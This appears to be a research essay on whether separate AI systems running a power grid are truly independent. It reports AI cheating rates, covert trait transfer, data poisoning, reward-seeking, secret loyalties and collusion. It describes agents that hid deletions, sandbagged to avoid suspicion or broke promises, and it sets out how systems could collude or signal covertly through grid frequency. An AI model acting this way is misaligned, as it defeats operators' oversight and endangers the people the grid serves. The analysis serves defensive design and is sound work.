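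Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, described in Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The table combines figures from the tracker, Faisal and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

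| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models have cheating rates from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how often its models cheat. Capability may be a poor guide too. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. According to the news site CyberScoop, the institute found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and its researchers suspect training techniques instead. Accuracy did predict shared mistakes, so cheating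 may well have different causes, which is a reason not to use one problem to estimate the other.

The wide range of cheating rates does not show that splitting control would help, because a rate measures how often a model cheats, not on which occasions. Two models that each cheat in 20% of runs across 25 scenarios could be cheating in the same scenarios or in different ones.

| Where the cheating happens | Each model's rate | Both cheat |
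|---|---|---|
| Each always cheats in the same five scenarios | 20% | 20% |
| Each always cheats in five scenarios, with no overlap | 20% | 0% |
| Each cheats in a fifth of its runs in every scenario | 20% | 4% |

A table of rates would look the same in all three cases. The two Claude models each cheated in 4.1% of runs, so they could cheat together in anywhere from none to 4.1% of paired runs. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs, which add up to 113.7%, so both must cheat in at least 13.7% of paired runs. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheats only in scenarios where Gemini 3.8 Flash always cheats, Flash would cheat every time Astra does, even though their rates are very different.

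To measure the overlap, evaluators would mainly need to change the calculation rather than the test. They would run every model many times on the same scenarios, with the same tools and instructions, and work out each model's cheating rate in each scenario. They would then multiply two models' rates in each scenario and average the results. This is Eckhardt and Lee's calculation with temptation in place of difficulty, and it gives the chance that two models with no contact both cheat in the same scenario.

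If seven systems vote and five must agree to act, an evaluator would have to measure how often at least five cheat at once, because this can't be calculated from how often each pair cheats together. The evaluator would also have to record what each model did, since the systems can force an action only if enough of them misbehave in the same way.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) comes close to this design. Kouremetis gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, and audited all 1,518 runs individually. Without a warning, all but one of the models cheated. The strictest warning cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated, and warnings increased cheating in four models. One run for each combination is too few to estimate every model's cheating rate on every task, but the data could show whether most of the models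 cheated on the same few tasks.

Overlap is much harder to measure in models that rarely cheat. If two models each cheat independently in 1% of runs, both cheat in one of every 10,000 paired runs on average, so an evaluator might need tens of thousands of runs to distinguish independent cheating from a small overlap. Cheating on a task is also much less serious than seizing a grid, although InternetUA mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct. Tests also cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. If several models shared a flaw that stayed hidden until an attacker used a particular phrase, their measured failure rates and overlap might all be close to zero.

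## When does common training turn separate systems into one?

Tests can miss a hidden flaw, so owners who want to know whether several systems might share one have to look at how developers made them. Systems built on the same base weights probably share such flaws, whichever company sells them. A common teacher model, overlapping web data and similar reward training can also spread a flaw, but less reliably, and using different base weights seems to mostly block one of these routes.

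### The same base weights

Developers usually make a model in two stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, and post-training uses example answers and rewards to turn it into an assistant or agent. Pretraining is expensive, so companies reuse base models. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o. A grid owner who used a planner from one of these generations and a checker from another would have two products built on the same base model.

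Further training may weaken an inherited flaw. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a flaw in a 6.9-billion-parameter model and then kept training it on clean text. The flaw slowly faded, and how fast depended on how they had mixed in the bad data. So two vendors could start from the same flawed weights and end up with models in which the flaw is stronger or weaker. Owners can't count on the flaw fading, because neither vendor would be trying to remove a flaw it didn't know about.

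### Learning a trait from numbers

In distillation, a student model learns whatever its teacher's answers show, including mistakes. A developer who notices an unwanted habit in the answers can filter it out before training, but that may not be enough. Cloud, Le and colleagues found in 2025 that a student can pick up a trait of its teacher from data with no apparent connection to the trait, which they called subliminal learning.

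*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment. The researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They trained a student model on those numbers, which never mentioned cats. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes named cats. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a small Qwen model from Alibaba.

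Harmful traits also passed from teacher models to student models. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* describes one student whose teacher was trained to give harmful answers. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the student output that it would end suffering by "eliminating humanity". But OpenAI's models could not influence Qwen in this way, and Qwen could not influence OpenAI's models.

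Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps to explain this limit, and a simplified version is short. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and a small change d to the teacher's weights gives it the trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is the matrix that describes how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. A training step that shrinks the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between this move and the teacher's own change is

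d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or at least doesn't move away, even if the input is only a list of numbers. If the student starts from different weights from the teacher's, the gap between their outputs mostly reflects general differences between the models, and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument also covers only small changes and doesn't show how far the student moves.

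Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that telling a teacher model to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a consistent direction, and that a student trained on the teacher's numbers learns nearly the same shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost all of the effect disappeared.

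Different models represent the same concept by different directions, which would explain why the trait seldom passes between them. Blank and colleagues tested this with two model families, Qwen and OLMo. Adding OLMo's own direction for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under that trait. But the directions did help between two OLMo models with different post-training, one for conversation and the other for step-by-step reasoning. Post-training alone may therefore do little to separate two models with the same base.

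A flaw that mattered on a grid would be harmful and more complex than a preference for cats. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complex traits, including a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. They trained Qwen teachers to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, and then trained students on number sequences the teachers had generated. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others. The teachers did so on 95.5% of prompts with female names and also on none of the others.

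In another experiment, researchers steered a teacher model to cheat in a chess environment where a model can win only by hacking the game. Its students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, although they had trained only on numbers. The original model tried in 10.9% of games, and students of teachers without the cheating habit tried in at most 7.3%.

These results depended on favourable conditions. The students mostly learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), which contain more information than the text itself. With text alone, the French backdoor needed 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, and peaked at 17.0%. The effect also did not transfer between different base models when Dubiński and colleagues taught a Qwen teacher to count letters. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers,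 against 9.3% for a control, although direct training on the task could raise its score to 80.9%.

### How well do different base models block the route?

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the random starting weights, the training text and its order, all of which are identical in copies of the same model. They used small open models, mainly Pythia with 160 million parameters and OLMo with about a billion. They then trained students on filtered numbers from teachers that preferred a certain animal. The table gives the share of students that favoured the animal more than any control student did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students.

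| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

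So a trait can pass between models with nothing obvious in common, contrary to what the earlier failures suggested, but it is much weaker in the student. The last column overstates transfer in the weak cases because it leaves out the students that did not beat the controls. The protection from different weights varied widely. The median rise was about 44 times smaller in Pythia when both starting weights and data order differed, but only about four times smaller in OLMo when both starting weights and text differed. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's language.

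Researchers also dispute whether the effect matters outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw it only with LoRA. But Tang and colleagues produced it when training all the weights of Pythia-160M too, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

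The protection is weakest when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that, in this case, preferences did not pass consistently better between same-model pairs than between different models. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of this transfer was hardly hidden, because the teacher gave animal words higher probabilities. In a related test that left out the animal words, almost nothing passed from the smaller of two Pythia models to the larger. A company that distils a rival's model through a public interface usually sees only text, but anyone who downloads published weights can compute the probabilities too.

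Ordinary prose may also transfer a trait to a wider range of models than numbers do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examines preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. Training on a biased selection of these pairs can push a model towards the intended trait, and this works on different student models. The paper also offers a defence, a method that recovers a description of the hidden trait from the data.

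Owners should therefore treat a common teacher as a partial link between two models. The link is strong if the models also share a base, or if the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. The link is probably weak if the student has a different base and learned only from filtered text on unrelated subjects.

### The same web pages

Independent developers may still train on the same web pages, and somebody may have planted a flaw in those pages (data poisoning). Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would mean a developer could dilute the poison by collecting more text.

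Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and each was trained on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents were designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, which included more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest models were trained on.

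This makes separately trained systems more vulnerable than if poisoning required a fixed percentage of the training data, because one set of pages could affect every developer who collects them, however much else each one collects. The pages would also plant the same trigger and response in all their systems, which is what it takes to force a harmful action through a vote. Giving the systems different base weights does not prevent this, because the poison is in the text used to train those weights.

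The experiment doesn't measure how likely this is. One team trained all the models by the same recipe, so the results don't show how often two real developers keep the same pages in their training data. The behaviours tested, producing gibberish and, in a further test, changing from English to German, are simple compared with, say, approving one particular bad switching plan. Today's leading models are probably far larger than 13 billion parameters, and their developers train them further after pretraining.

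Developers also filter web text, but this keeps their systems separate only if their filters catch different things. A filter that discards half of all pages at random will discard about half of the planted ones, and may still keep many. A flaw would affect one developer's system and not another's only if one of them had a filter that detected the planted pages.

### The same contractors and tests

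Post-training offers a similar route. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that taught the models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors. They note that an adversary could infiltrate a contractor, but that the practicality of this is less well studied. A contractor that served several AI companies could pass the same poisoned examples to all of them. Which companies share contractors is mostly not public, so an owner has little information for judging this risk.

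A shared test suite lets the same flaws survive in separate systems, rather than introducing them. SemiAnalysis describes GDPval, a set of professional tasks from OpenAI, as skewed towards unusually specific digital work. If five developers each revised a model until it did well on such a suite, the weaknesses left in all five models would be ones the suite doesn't test for. Knight and Leveson suggested much the same about the testing of the programs students wrote for their experiment.

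### Similar rewards, with nothing shared

Models may also become similar without sharing any training material. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model can learn to do the tasks as intended, or it can learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. The second habit, called reward-seeking, may look just like good behaviour during training, because doing the task usually scores well.

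In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell whether a model acts on what it believes the grader rewards or on what it believes its developer values. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

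| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. OpenAI had not given these versions safety training, so released models may behave better. Højmark and colleagues also cite signs of the habit in Anthropic's models. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. Claude Mythos once gained unauthorised access to the right answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

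*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from Apollo Research with coauthors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, suggests why separate companies might end up with similar AI systems. Its mathematical framework describes how traits spread during reinforcement learning and predicts that, with computing power held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

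*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, gives the intuition with a toy model. An AI can approach each task either by thinking about the grader (reward-seeking) or by using a habit that suits only that task. Training makes it use the better-scoring approach more often, and each approach improves with practice. If 10,000 practice runs are spread over ten tasks, each habit gets up to 1,000 runs to improve. With a thousand tasks, each habit gets at most ten, but skill at guessing what graders want can still build up over all 10,000. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking overtakes the task-specific habits when the tasks are varied enough, even if it starts out rare.

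This depends on the skill carrying over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post acknowledges its other unrealistic assumptions, such as that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a reward-seeker perform it. One reader objected that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should favour general skills of every kind, most of which developers want.

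*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. The effect may require more training, or more varied training, than Olmo had. One replication on one model can't settle whether it does, but it does mean that an owner shouldn't assume every vendor's model is a reward-seeker.

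If several systems were reward-seekers, they would still not share a goal, because each would be trying to satisfy whatever it believed was grading it. They would fail together when the same score applied to all of them. Suppose the owners of the example grid rate all seven systems by the number of outages longer than five minutes. A plan that repeatedly cuts off one district for four minutes would score well, and seven reward-seekers might all vote for it even if their developers had shared nothing. Reward-seekers could also become unreliable at once if their monitoring failed, though they wouldn't necessarily then act alike.

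### Secret loyalties and their heirs

The flaws above could all be accidents or crude sabotage, but someone might go further and train a hidden allegiance, called a secret loyalty, into a model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users being told. The actor could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that made the model.

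Kwon and colleagues report that people can already train simple versions into models with published weights, and that these versions evade auditors who can only question the model. They also mention a deployed leading model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that one person's views can get special weight in a widely used product, though it is far less serious than helping someone seize a grid.

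Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a range of such loyalties, from a fixed trigger that sets off a fixed action, much like the French backdoor, to a broad loyalty where the model judges for itself when and how it can help. Dubiński and colleagues list secret loyalties among the traits they fear could spread through distillation, but they tested backdoors and cheating instead because loyalties are hard to elicit and measure. It is therefore still unknown whether a broad loyalty would survive distillation.

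A secret loyalty could pass from one model to the next if the new version starts from the same weights or learns from the old model's outputs. A company could avoid both by training a new base model from scratch on other data. But *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a scenario, from work by Davidson, in which secretly loyal systems take over AI research, tamper with the training of their successors to give them the same loyalty, and finally seize power for their hidden principal. Training from scratch would not stop the loyalty from spreading this way if the old model writes the training code or chooses the data.

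An attacker might plan for this. *Secretly loyal AIs* argues that a loyalty in Claude 4 Opus, a 2025 model, would have gained an attacker nothing of value, and that a patient attacker would wait for a model that could stage a coup, persuade people better than any human can, or put loyalties into future AI systems. According to the paper, a model could pass on loyalties with only junior-level skill in programming, security and machine-learning research, plus the ability to carry a project through and an understanding of how people oversee AI.

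The same thing could happen between companies. If developers at one vendor rely on another vendor's model to write their training code, a loyalty in that model could reach products that have different weights and share no teacher model. Forethought's worry about weapons designed with a single project's AI applies to AI models too. An owner tracing lineages should therefore ask which AI models each developer used to help build its model, as well as which models it was derived from.

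### Nine systems from five vendors

Suppose a larger grid runs nine AI systems from five vendors. The grid's owners ask each vendor which base model it used and whether it trained on another model's outputs.

| Systems | Vendor | Base model | Teacher | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Alder | Alder's own | None | A |
| 4, 5 | Birch | Birch's own | Alder's model | A |
| 6 | Cedar | Cedar's own, with published weights | None | B |
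| 7, 8 | Dogwood | Cedar's | None | B |
| 9 | Elm | Elm's own | None | C |

Without a trusted vote counter, the grid can survive one bad group only if no three groups together include every system. If the systems are grouped by vendor, the three largest groups cover seven of the nine, so the grid passes. It also passes if they are grouped by base model, because the three largest of the four groups cover eight. Grouping by lineage gives only three groups, of five, three and one, which together cover all nine, so the grid fails. The grid is the same in each case, and only the owners' knowledge of it has changed. With a trusted counter, it would survive one bad lineage, provided each lineage had one vote.

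The number of lineages depends on what Birch trained on, which only Birch and perhaps Alder know. If Birch used a broad range of Alder's answers, or Alder's probabilities, the owners should keep its systems in lineage A. If it used only a small amount of filtered text on a narrow subject, the evidence from different base models suggests that little would have carried over, and the owners could reasonably count Birch as a fourth lineage. The grid would then pass without a counter.

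Flaws also pass in only one direction, so a flaw that arose at Birch would not spread back to Alder and would compromise two systems instead of five. The voting rule has to survive the worst case for that group, which is Lineage A.

A supplier in Elm's position is preferable. Microsoft AI (2026) describes its MAI-Thinking-1 this way, as trained from scratch without distillation from third-party models. Such a statement covers weights and teacher models, but it doesn't rule out training on web pages that other developers also collected. If Alder, Cedar and Elm had all trained on the same poisoned pages, the nine systems would be a single lineage for that flaw.

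### When is the redundancy real?

Using several AI systems, even from different vendors, provides no real redundancy if they all run on the same base weights. A hidden flaw in the base is likely to be in all of them, and further training removes it only by luck. Models with different weights have the same problem, whoever supplies them, if one compromised model has shaped the training of all the others.

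Systems with different base weights are partially redundant if they share a teacher, much of their web data, a contractor or a style of reward training. They are protected against a flaw that arose within one company's own training, and fairly well protected against traits hidden in another model's filtered answers. They may have no protection against a poisoned web page or a badly chosen score that applies to all of them.

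The systems provide real redundancy only if they have different base weights, no common teacher, and decisive training data from different sources, and if their developers did not rely on the same AI to build them. Their owners also need to score them differently enough that no single bad plan can satisfy every scoring method. Elm's system may meet the conditions on weights and teachers, but the owners would still have to find out where Elm got its reward tasks and which model wrote its training code.

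## Would separate AI systems have reason to join forces?

AI systems that share no flaw could still side with one another against the grid's owners. Collusion means that AI systems cooperate in ways their operators did not intend and would reject. Each system needs only something to gain, even if the systems have no common origin. Researchers disagree about how hard collusion would be to prevent. Much depends on whether the systems can trust one another's promises, and running a grid would give them many chances to build that trust.

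### Drexler's conditions

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that designers can readily prevent collusion between AI systems. He was answering a common objection to checks and balances, that AI systems far more capable than people would recognize any such scheme and work together anyway. The report lists five conditions that make collusion easier, each paired with an opposite that makes it harder. His essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) includes a sixth pair, on communication.

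| | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | The plot can succeed anyway | The plot fails |
| Likeness | Similar pasts and aims | Different pasts, opposed aims |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Only a few narrow channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible to all | One-off and mostly hidden |
| Shared knowledge | Every system knows how things stand | Each lacks much of the strategic picture |

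Drexler thinks good engineering favours the right-hand column anyway. Someone who wants better answers will ask several different systems and have others criticise the results, and any one critic could expose a deception. Someone who wants stable results will give a fixed model one problem at a time, with no memory of earlier ones, so each decision is close to a one-off.

Drexler also considers a worst case in which every highly capable system, even a nearly isolated one, works out that others like it exist and decides to cooperate with them. He replies that such a system would also work out that it faces systems unlike itself, including judges and competitors, and conclude that deception is risky.

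Drexler claims only that some arrangements of AI systems prevent collusion, and he has in mind systems that answer questions. In the 2025 essay, AI systems propose plans, humans choose among them, specialised agents carry them out in small steps, and other systems monitor the work. A later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, describes very capable AI working "without autonomous agents pursuing their own agendas". A system with no aim beyond its current task would gain nothing from colluding. The seven systems on the example grid fit this description less well, because they would operate equipment for months.

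### A bargain that leaves humans out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, takes the opposite view in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He argues that people could not join in this cooperation because they can't reason reliably about the systems' code, and so can't tell which promises the systems would keep.

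In his example, one AI system designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to make as many staples as possible. Another system checks the designs and secretly wants to make paperclips. The designer doesn't need to know what the checker wants. It can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs, and a checker that can verify this commitment has a reason to approve them. In a simpler version, the design contains the code for a new AI system, and the checker can see that this system would divide the universe between the two.

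The example weakens one of Drexler's conditions, because systems with different aims can still strike a bargain. They would have nothing to bargain over if one system's gain were always the other's loss, but owners can only approximate this. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, points out in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015) that even two systems trained to compete may both score well if they can change the set-up. For example, a planner and a checker scored against each other could both get full marks by taking over the scoring.

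The bargain still depends on the checker being able to verify the designer's promise. Otherwise the checker has no reason to rely on it, since the designer could take everything once the checker approved its design.

### Programs that can read each other

Suppose the planner and the checker on the example grid have both tampered with the logs, and each must decide once whether to report the other. The table gives the planner's payoff first, then the checker's.

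| | Checker keeps quiet | Checker reports |
|---|---|---|
| Planner keeps quiet | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Planner reports | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The planner does better by reporting whether the checker keeps quiet (3 instead of 2) or reports (1 instead of 0). The same holds for the checker, so both report and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both kept quiet. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in this case it protects the grid's owners because it leads both systems to report.

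Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that this protection can disappear if each player hands its decision to a program that can read the other player's program. Suppose both players use the same program, which keeps quiet if the other player's program is identical to it and reports otherwise. Both programs then keep quiet, and each player gets 2. If the planner switches to any other program, the checker's program reports it, and the planner gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, even though they play only once and exchange no messages during the game.

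Tennenholtz extends the result to any number of players. Programs of this kind punish any player that deviates, so they can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others set out to hurt it. Having many AI systems may therefore not prevent collusion if the systems can read one another's programs.

The identity test is fragile, though. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code would make the other copy defect against it. Programs from separate vendors would also fail the test.

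In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced the identity test with a proof. In the grid example, their program FairBot would keep quiet if it could prove that the other program would keep quiet towards it, and would otherwise report. Two FairBots would both keep quiet, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic which says that if we can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the statement does have a proof.

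If the statement "both programs keep quiet" had a proof, each FairBot would find the proof and keep quiet, so the statement would be true. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, and given enough computing power both programs find it and keep quiet.

This works even if the two programs are written in different programming languages, so separate development does not in principle prevent cooperation between systems that can prove things about each other. FairBot also never keeps quiet when the other program reports it.

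### What the bargain requires

To cooperate by reading each other's code, each system has to see the other's code, prove something about how it will behave, and know that the same code will actually run. All three are difficult with AI models. Many vendors keep their models' weights secret, behaviour depends on billions of those weights, and a copy of them doesn't show what is running on a rival's server. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano expects early powerful systems to be too messy to reason about each other's code in this way. They would have to judge one another by behaviour, as people do.

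However, weaker evidence might be enough for AI systems to cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies players who see only a single number for how similar they are to each other. It proves that these players can reach the same cooperative outcomes as players with full access to each other's code, and reports experiments in which simple machine-learning methods learned to cooperate.

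*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) examines players who are partly transparent to each other. It finds that full cooperation is stable above a sharp threshold of transparency and never stable below it. Above the threshold, simulated populations nearly always reached full cooperation. The threshold was higher for more cautious players. In the paper's motivating example, which concerns oversight, this cooperation is collusion. If real systems behave similarly, owners might see no collusion in tests and then a great deal after a small increase in what the systems can learn about one another.

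An AI system also doesn't have to be readable itself if it can hand its decision to a short, readable program. Two systems on the grid could both inspect a small script that shares the breaker passwords among every system that helped obtain them. Owners can make this harder by not letting the systems run code they wrote themselves.

Auditors need access to a model's weights and internal activity to look for hidden flaws, but the same access could help another AI system verify the model's promises. Owners can give auditors this access and withhold it from the other systems on the grid, unless the model's weights are published.

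### Copies of the same model

Copies need the least evidence about one another. If two copies know that they run on the same model, each can predict the other by considering what it would do itself. Barasz and colleagues recall an argument from the 1960s that a player facing someone who reasons exactly alike should expect both to make the same choice. Both then get 2 if they keep quiet and 1 if they don't, so both should keep quiet. Decision theorists dispute this, partly because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. But two copies given the same information will tend to choose alike, whichever theory is right.

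Copies of the same model may not face this dilemma, because the payoffs above assume that each system cares only about its own result. If a model has a secret loyalty to one person, every copy serves that person, and none has a reason to report another. But if each copy pursues its own score, a reward for reporting could set them against one another.

Critics of Drexler have raised the problem of collusion among copies of the same model, and nobody has a reliable way to make a model treat its copy like an unrelated system. Drexler accepts that such collusion needs careful handling, and that some designs must treat several copies as a single source of information. He also suggests limiting copies' messages, rerunning their decisions from saved states to see what else they would have done, and denying them a shared clock so that they can't time a joint action. Removing clocks would be hard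 in a grid of AI systems that vote, because the grid needs them to detect missing messages.

### Can training keep them apart?

Christiano's main objection to Yudkowsky is that developers can create checks and balances through training, without relying on AI systems' self-interest. They can keep training and selecting until they find a system that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals. He says Yudkowsky's argument requires both that AI systems would cooperate with one another and that the behaviour developers can train for would not work as a check.

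His 2015 essay explains why ordinary training might prevent collusion. Training compares a model with slightly altered versions of itself on the same cases and moves it towards the versions that score better. Suppose a checker lets a bad plan pass in return for a future favour. A version that blocked the plan would have scored better on that case, so training pushes the checker towards blocking. Under idealised conditions, the model's total score over many cases is provably almost as good as any fixed alternative would get on the same cases, including a checker that blocks every bad plan.

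Real neural networks don't meet those conditions. Christiano also limits his argument to systems trained for immediate results and advises against combining several agents with conflicting long-term goals. He concedes that training might produce an agent prone to collusion if that were the easiest way to do well at the tasks.

Training also depends on the scorer recognising bad plans. If the checker fails to flag a subtle plan to seize the grid and the scorer misses it too, training won't correct the checker's mistake. A reward-seeking checker might also report every plot when it believes it is being scored, and stop when it believes it isn't.

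Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for systems that have long-term goals and can verify each other's commitments, while Drexler's is strongest for narrow systems without those goals or that ability. *AGI Ruin* says that playing AI systems off against each other stops working once they are advanced enough to coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, so it could work before then. Owners can't tell from either argument when their own systems will reach that point.

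### One informer among five

Drexler argues for using many AI systems because the more systems a plot needs, the more likely it is that one will report it. Suppose a plot needs five systems, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the probability that all five keep quiet is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If they always make the same decision, the probability is 70%, the same as for a single system.

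| How the five systems decide | Chance that the plot stays secret |
|---|---|
| Each independently | 17% |
| As three groups, alike within each | 34% |
| As two groups, alike within each | 49% |
| All alike | 70% |

If each of ten systems has a 70% chance of going along with a plot, the chance that all ten do is about 3% if they decide independently, but still 70% if they always decide alike. Copies of one model might decide alike, and so might systems from one lineage, though a shared flaw doesn't guarantee that they would make the same decision.

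The 30% would also depend on what each system expects the others to do. Suppose each member would gain as much from a successful plot as it would lose from a failed one, and would gain nothing by reporting it. A system can then expect to gain from joining only if the chance that all the others keep quiet is above 50%. With five systems, each of the other four must be at least 84% likely to keep quiet, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. With twenty, each of the other nineteen must be about 96% likely to.

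Independence makes a plot among AI systems easier to expose and less tempting to join. If a system's four potential partners are each only 70% likely to keep quiet, the chance that all four will is 24%, and joining is too risky to be worthwhile. A system that works this out should report the plot, which makes joining even less attractive to the rest. But if the systems know that they will all decide alike, each can count on the others' silence, and joining becomes worthwhile.

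Plotters would also choose whom to tell. With a quorum of five on the example grid, they could leave out the two systems most likely to report them, or the four most likely if they only wanted to block an action. A report also helps only if someone believes it and acts on it, which was one of Karnofsky's doubts about having AI systems accuse one another.

### Which conditions can a grid meet?

Owners can require several AI systems to vote for a dangerous action before it goes ahead, so that a plot would need more members. Splitting control can't do this on its own. Owners can also buy systems from different lineages and reward the systems that check the planners' work for finding faults in it.

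Owners could let any system halt an action until a person has reviewed it, so that a single defector could stop a plot. This would work for repairs and changes to access, which can wait, but not for emergencies, because one system could hold up an urgent response, just as it could if decisions had to be unanimous. False alarms would be a burden even without sabotage. Suppose the grid sets dispatch every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and each of the seven systems wrongly objects to one decision in a thousand. The engineers would face about two false alarms a day from dispatch alone, and might start to dismiss them.

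Restricting communication is much harder. The systems that run power stations, voltage and load shedding have to exchange information all day. Even if the owners cut every direct link, the system that controls the generators could signal the others by making tiny changes in output, which they could detect in the grid's frequency. One yes-or-no signal a minute adds up to 1,440 bits a day, enough for about 180 letters of text. Christiano argues more generally that any two systems that can observe each other can turn those observations into messages. Owners can monitor and narrow these channels but probably can't close them.

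Grid control also consists almost entirely of repeated decisions. Christiano shows why repetition matters with an example of two agents who can each steal a cookie worth 1 point. Either agent can stop the other's theft, which earns the agent who stops it 1 point and costs the thief 2. If they meet only once, each does best by stopping the other, but if they meet every day, each can let the other steal for as long as the other does the same.

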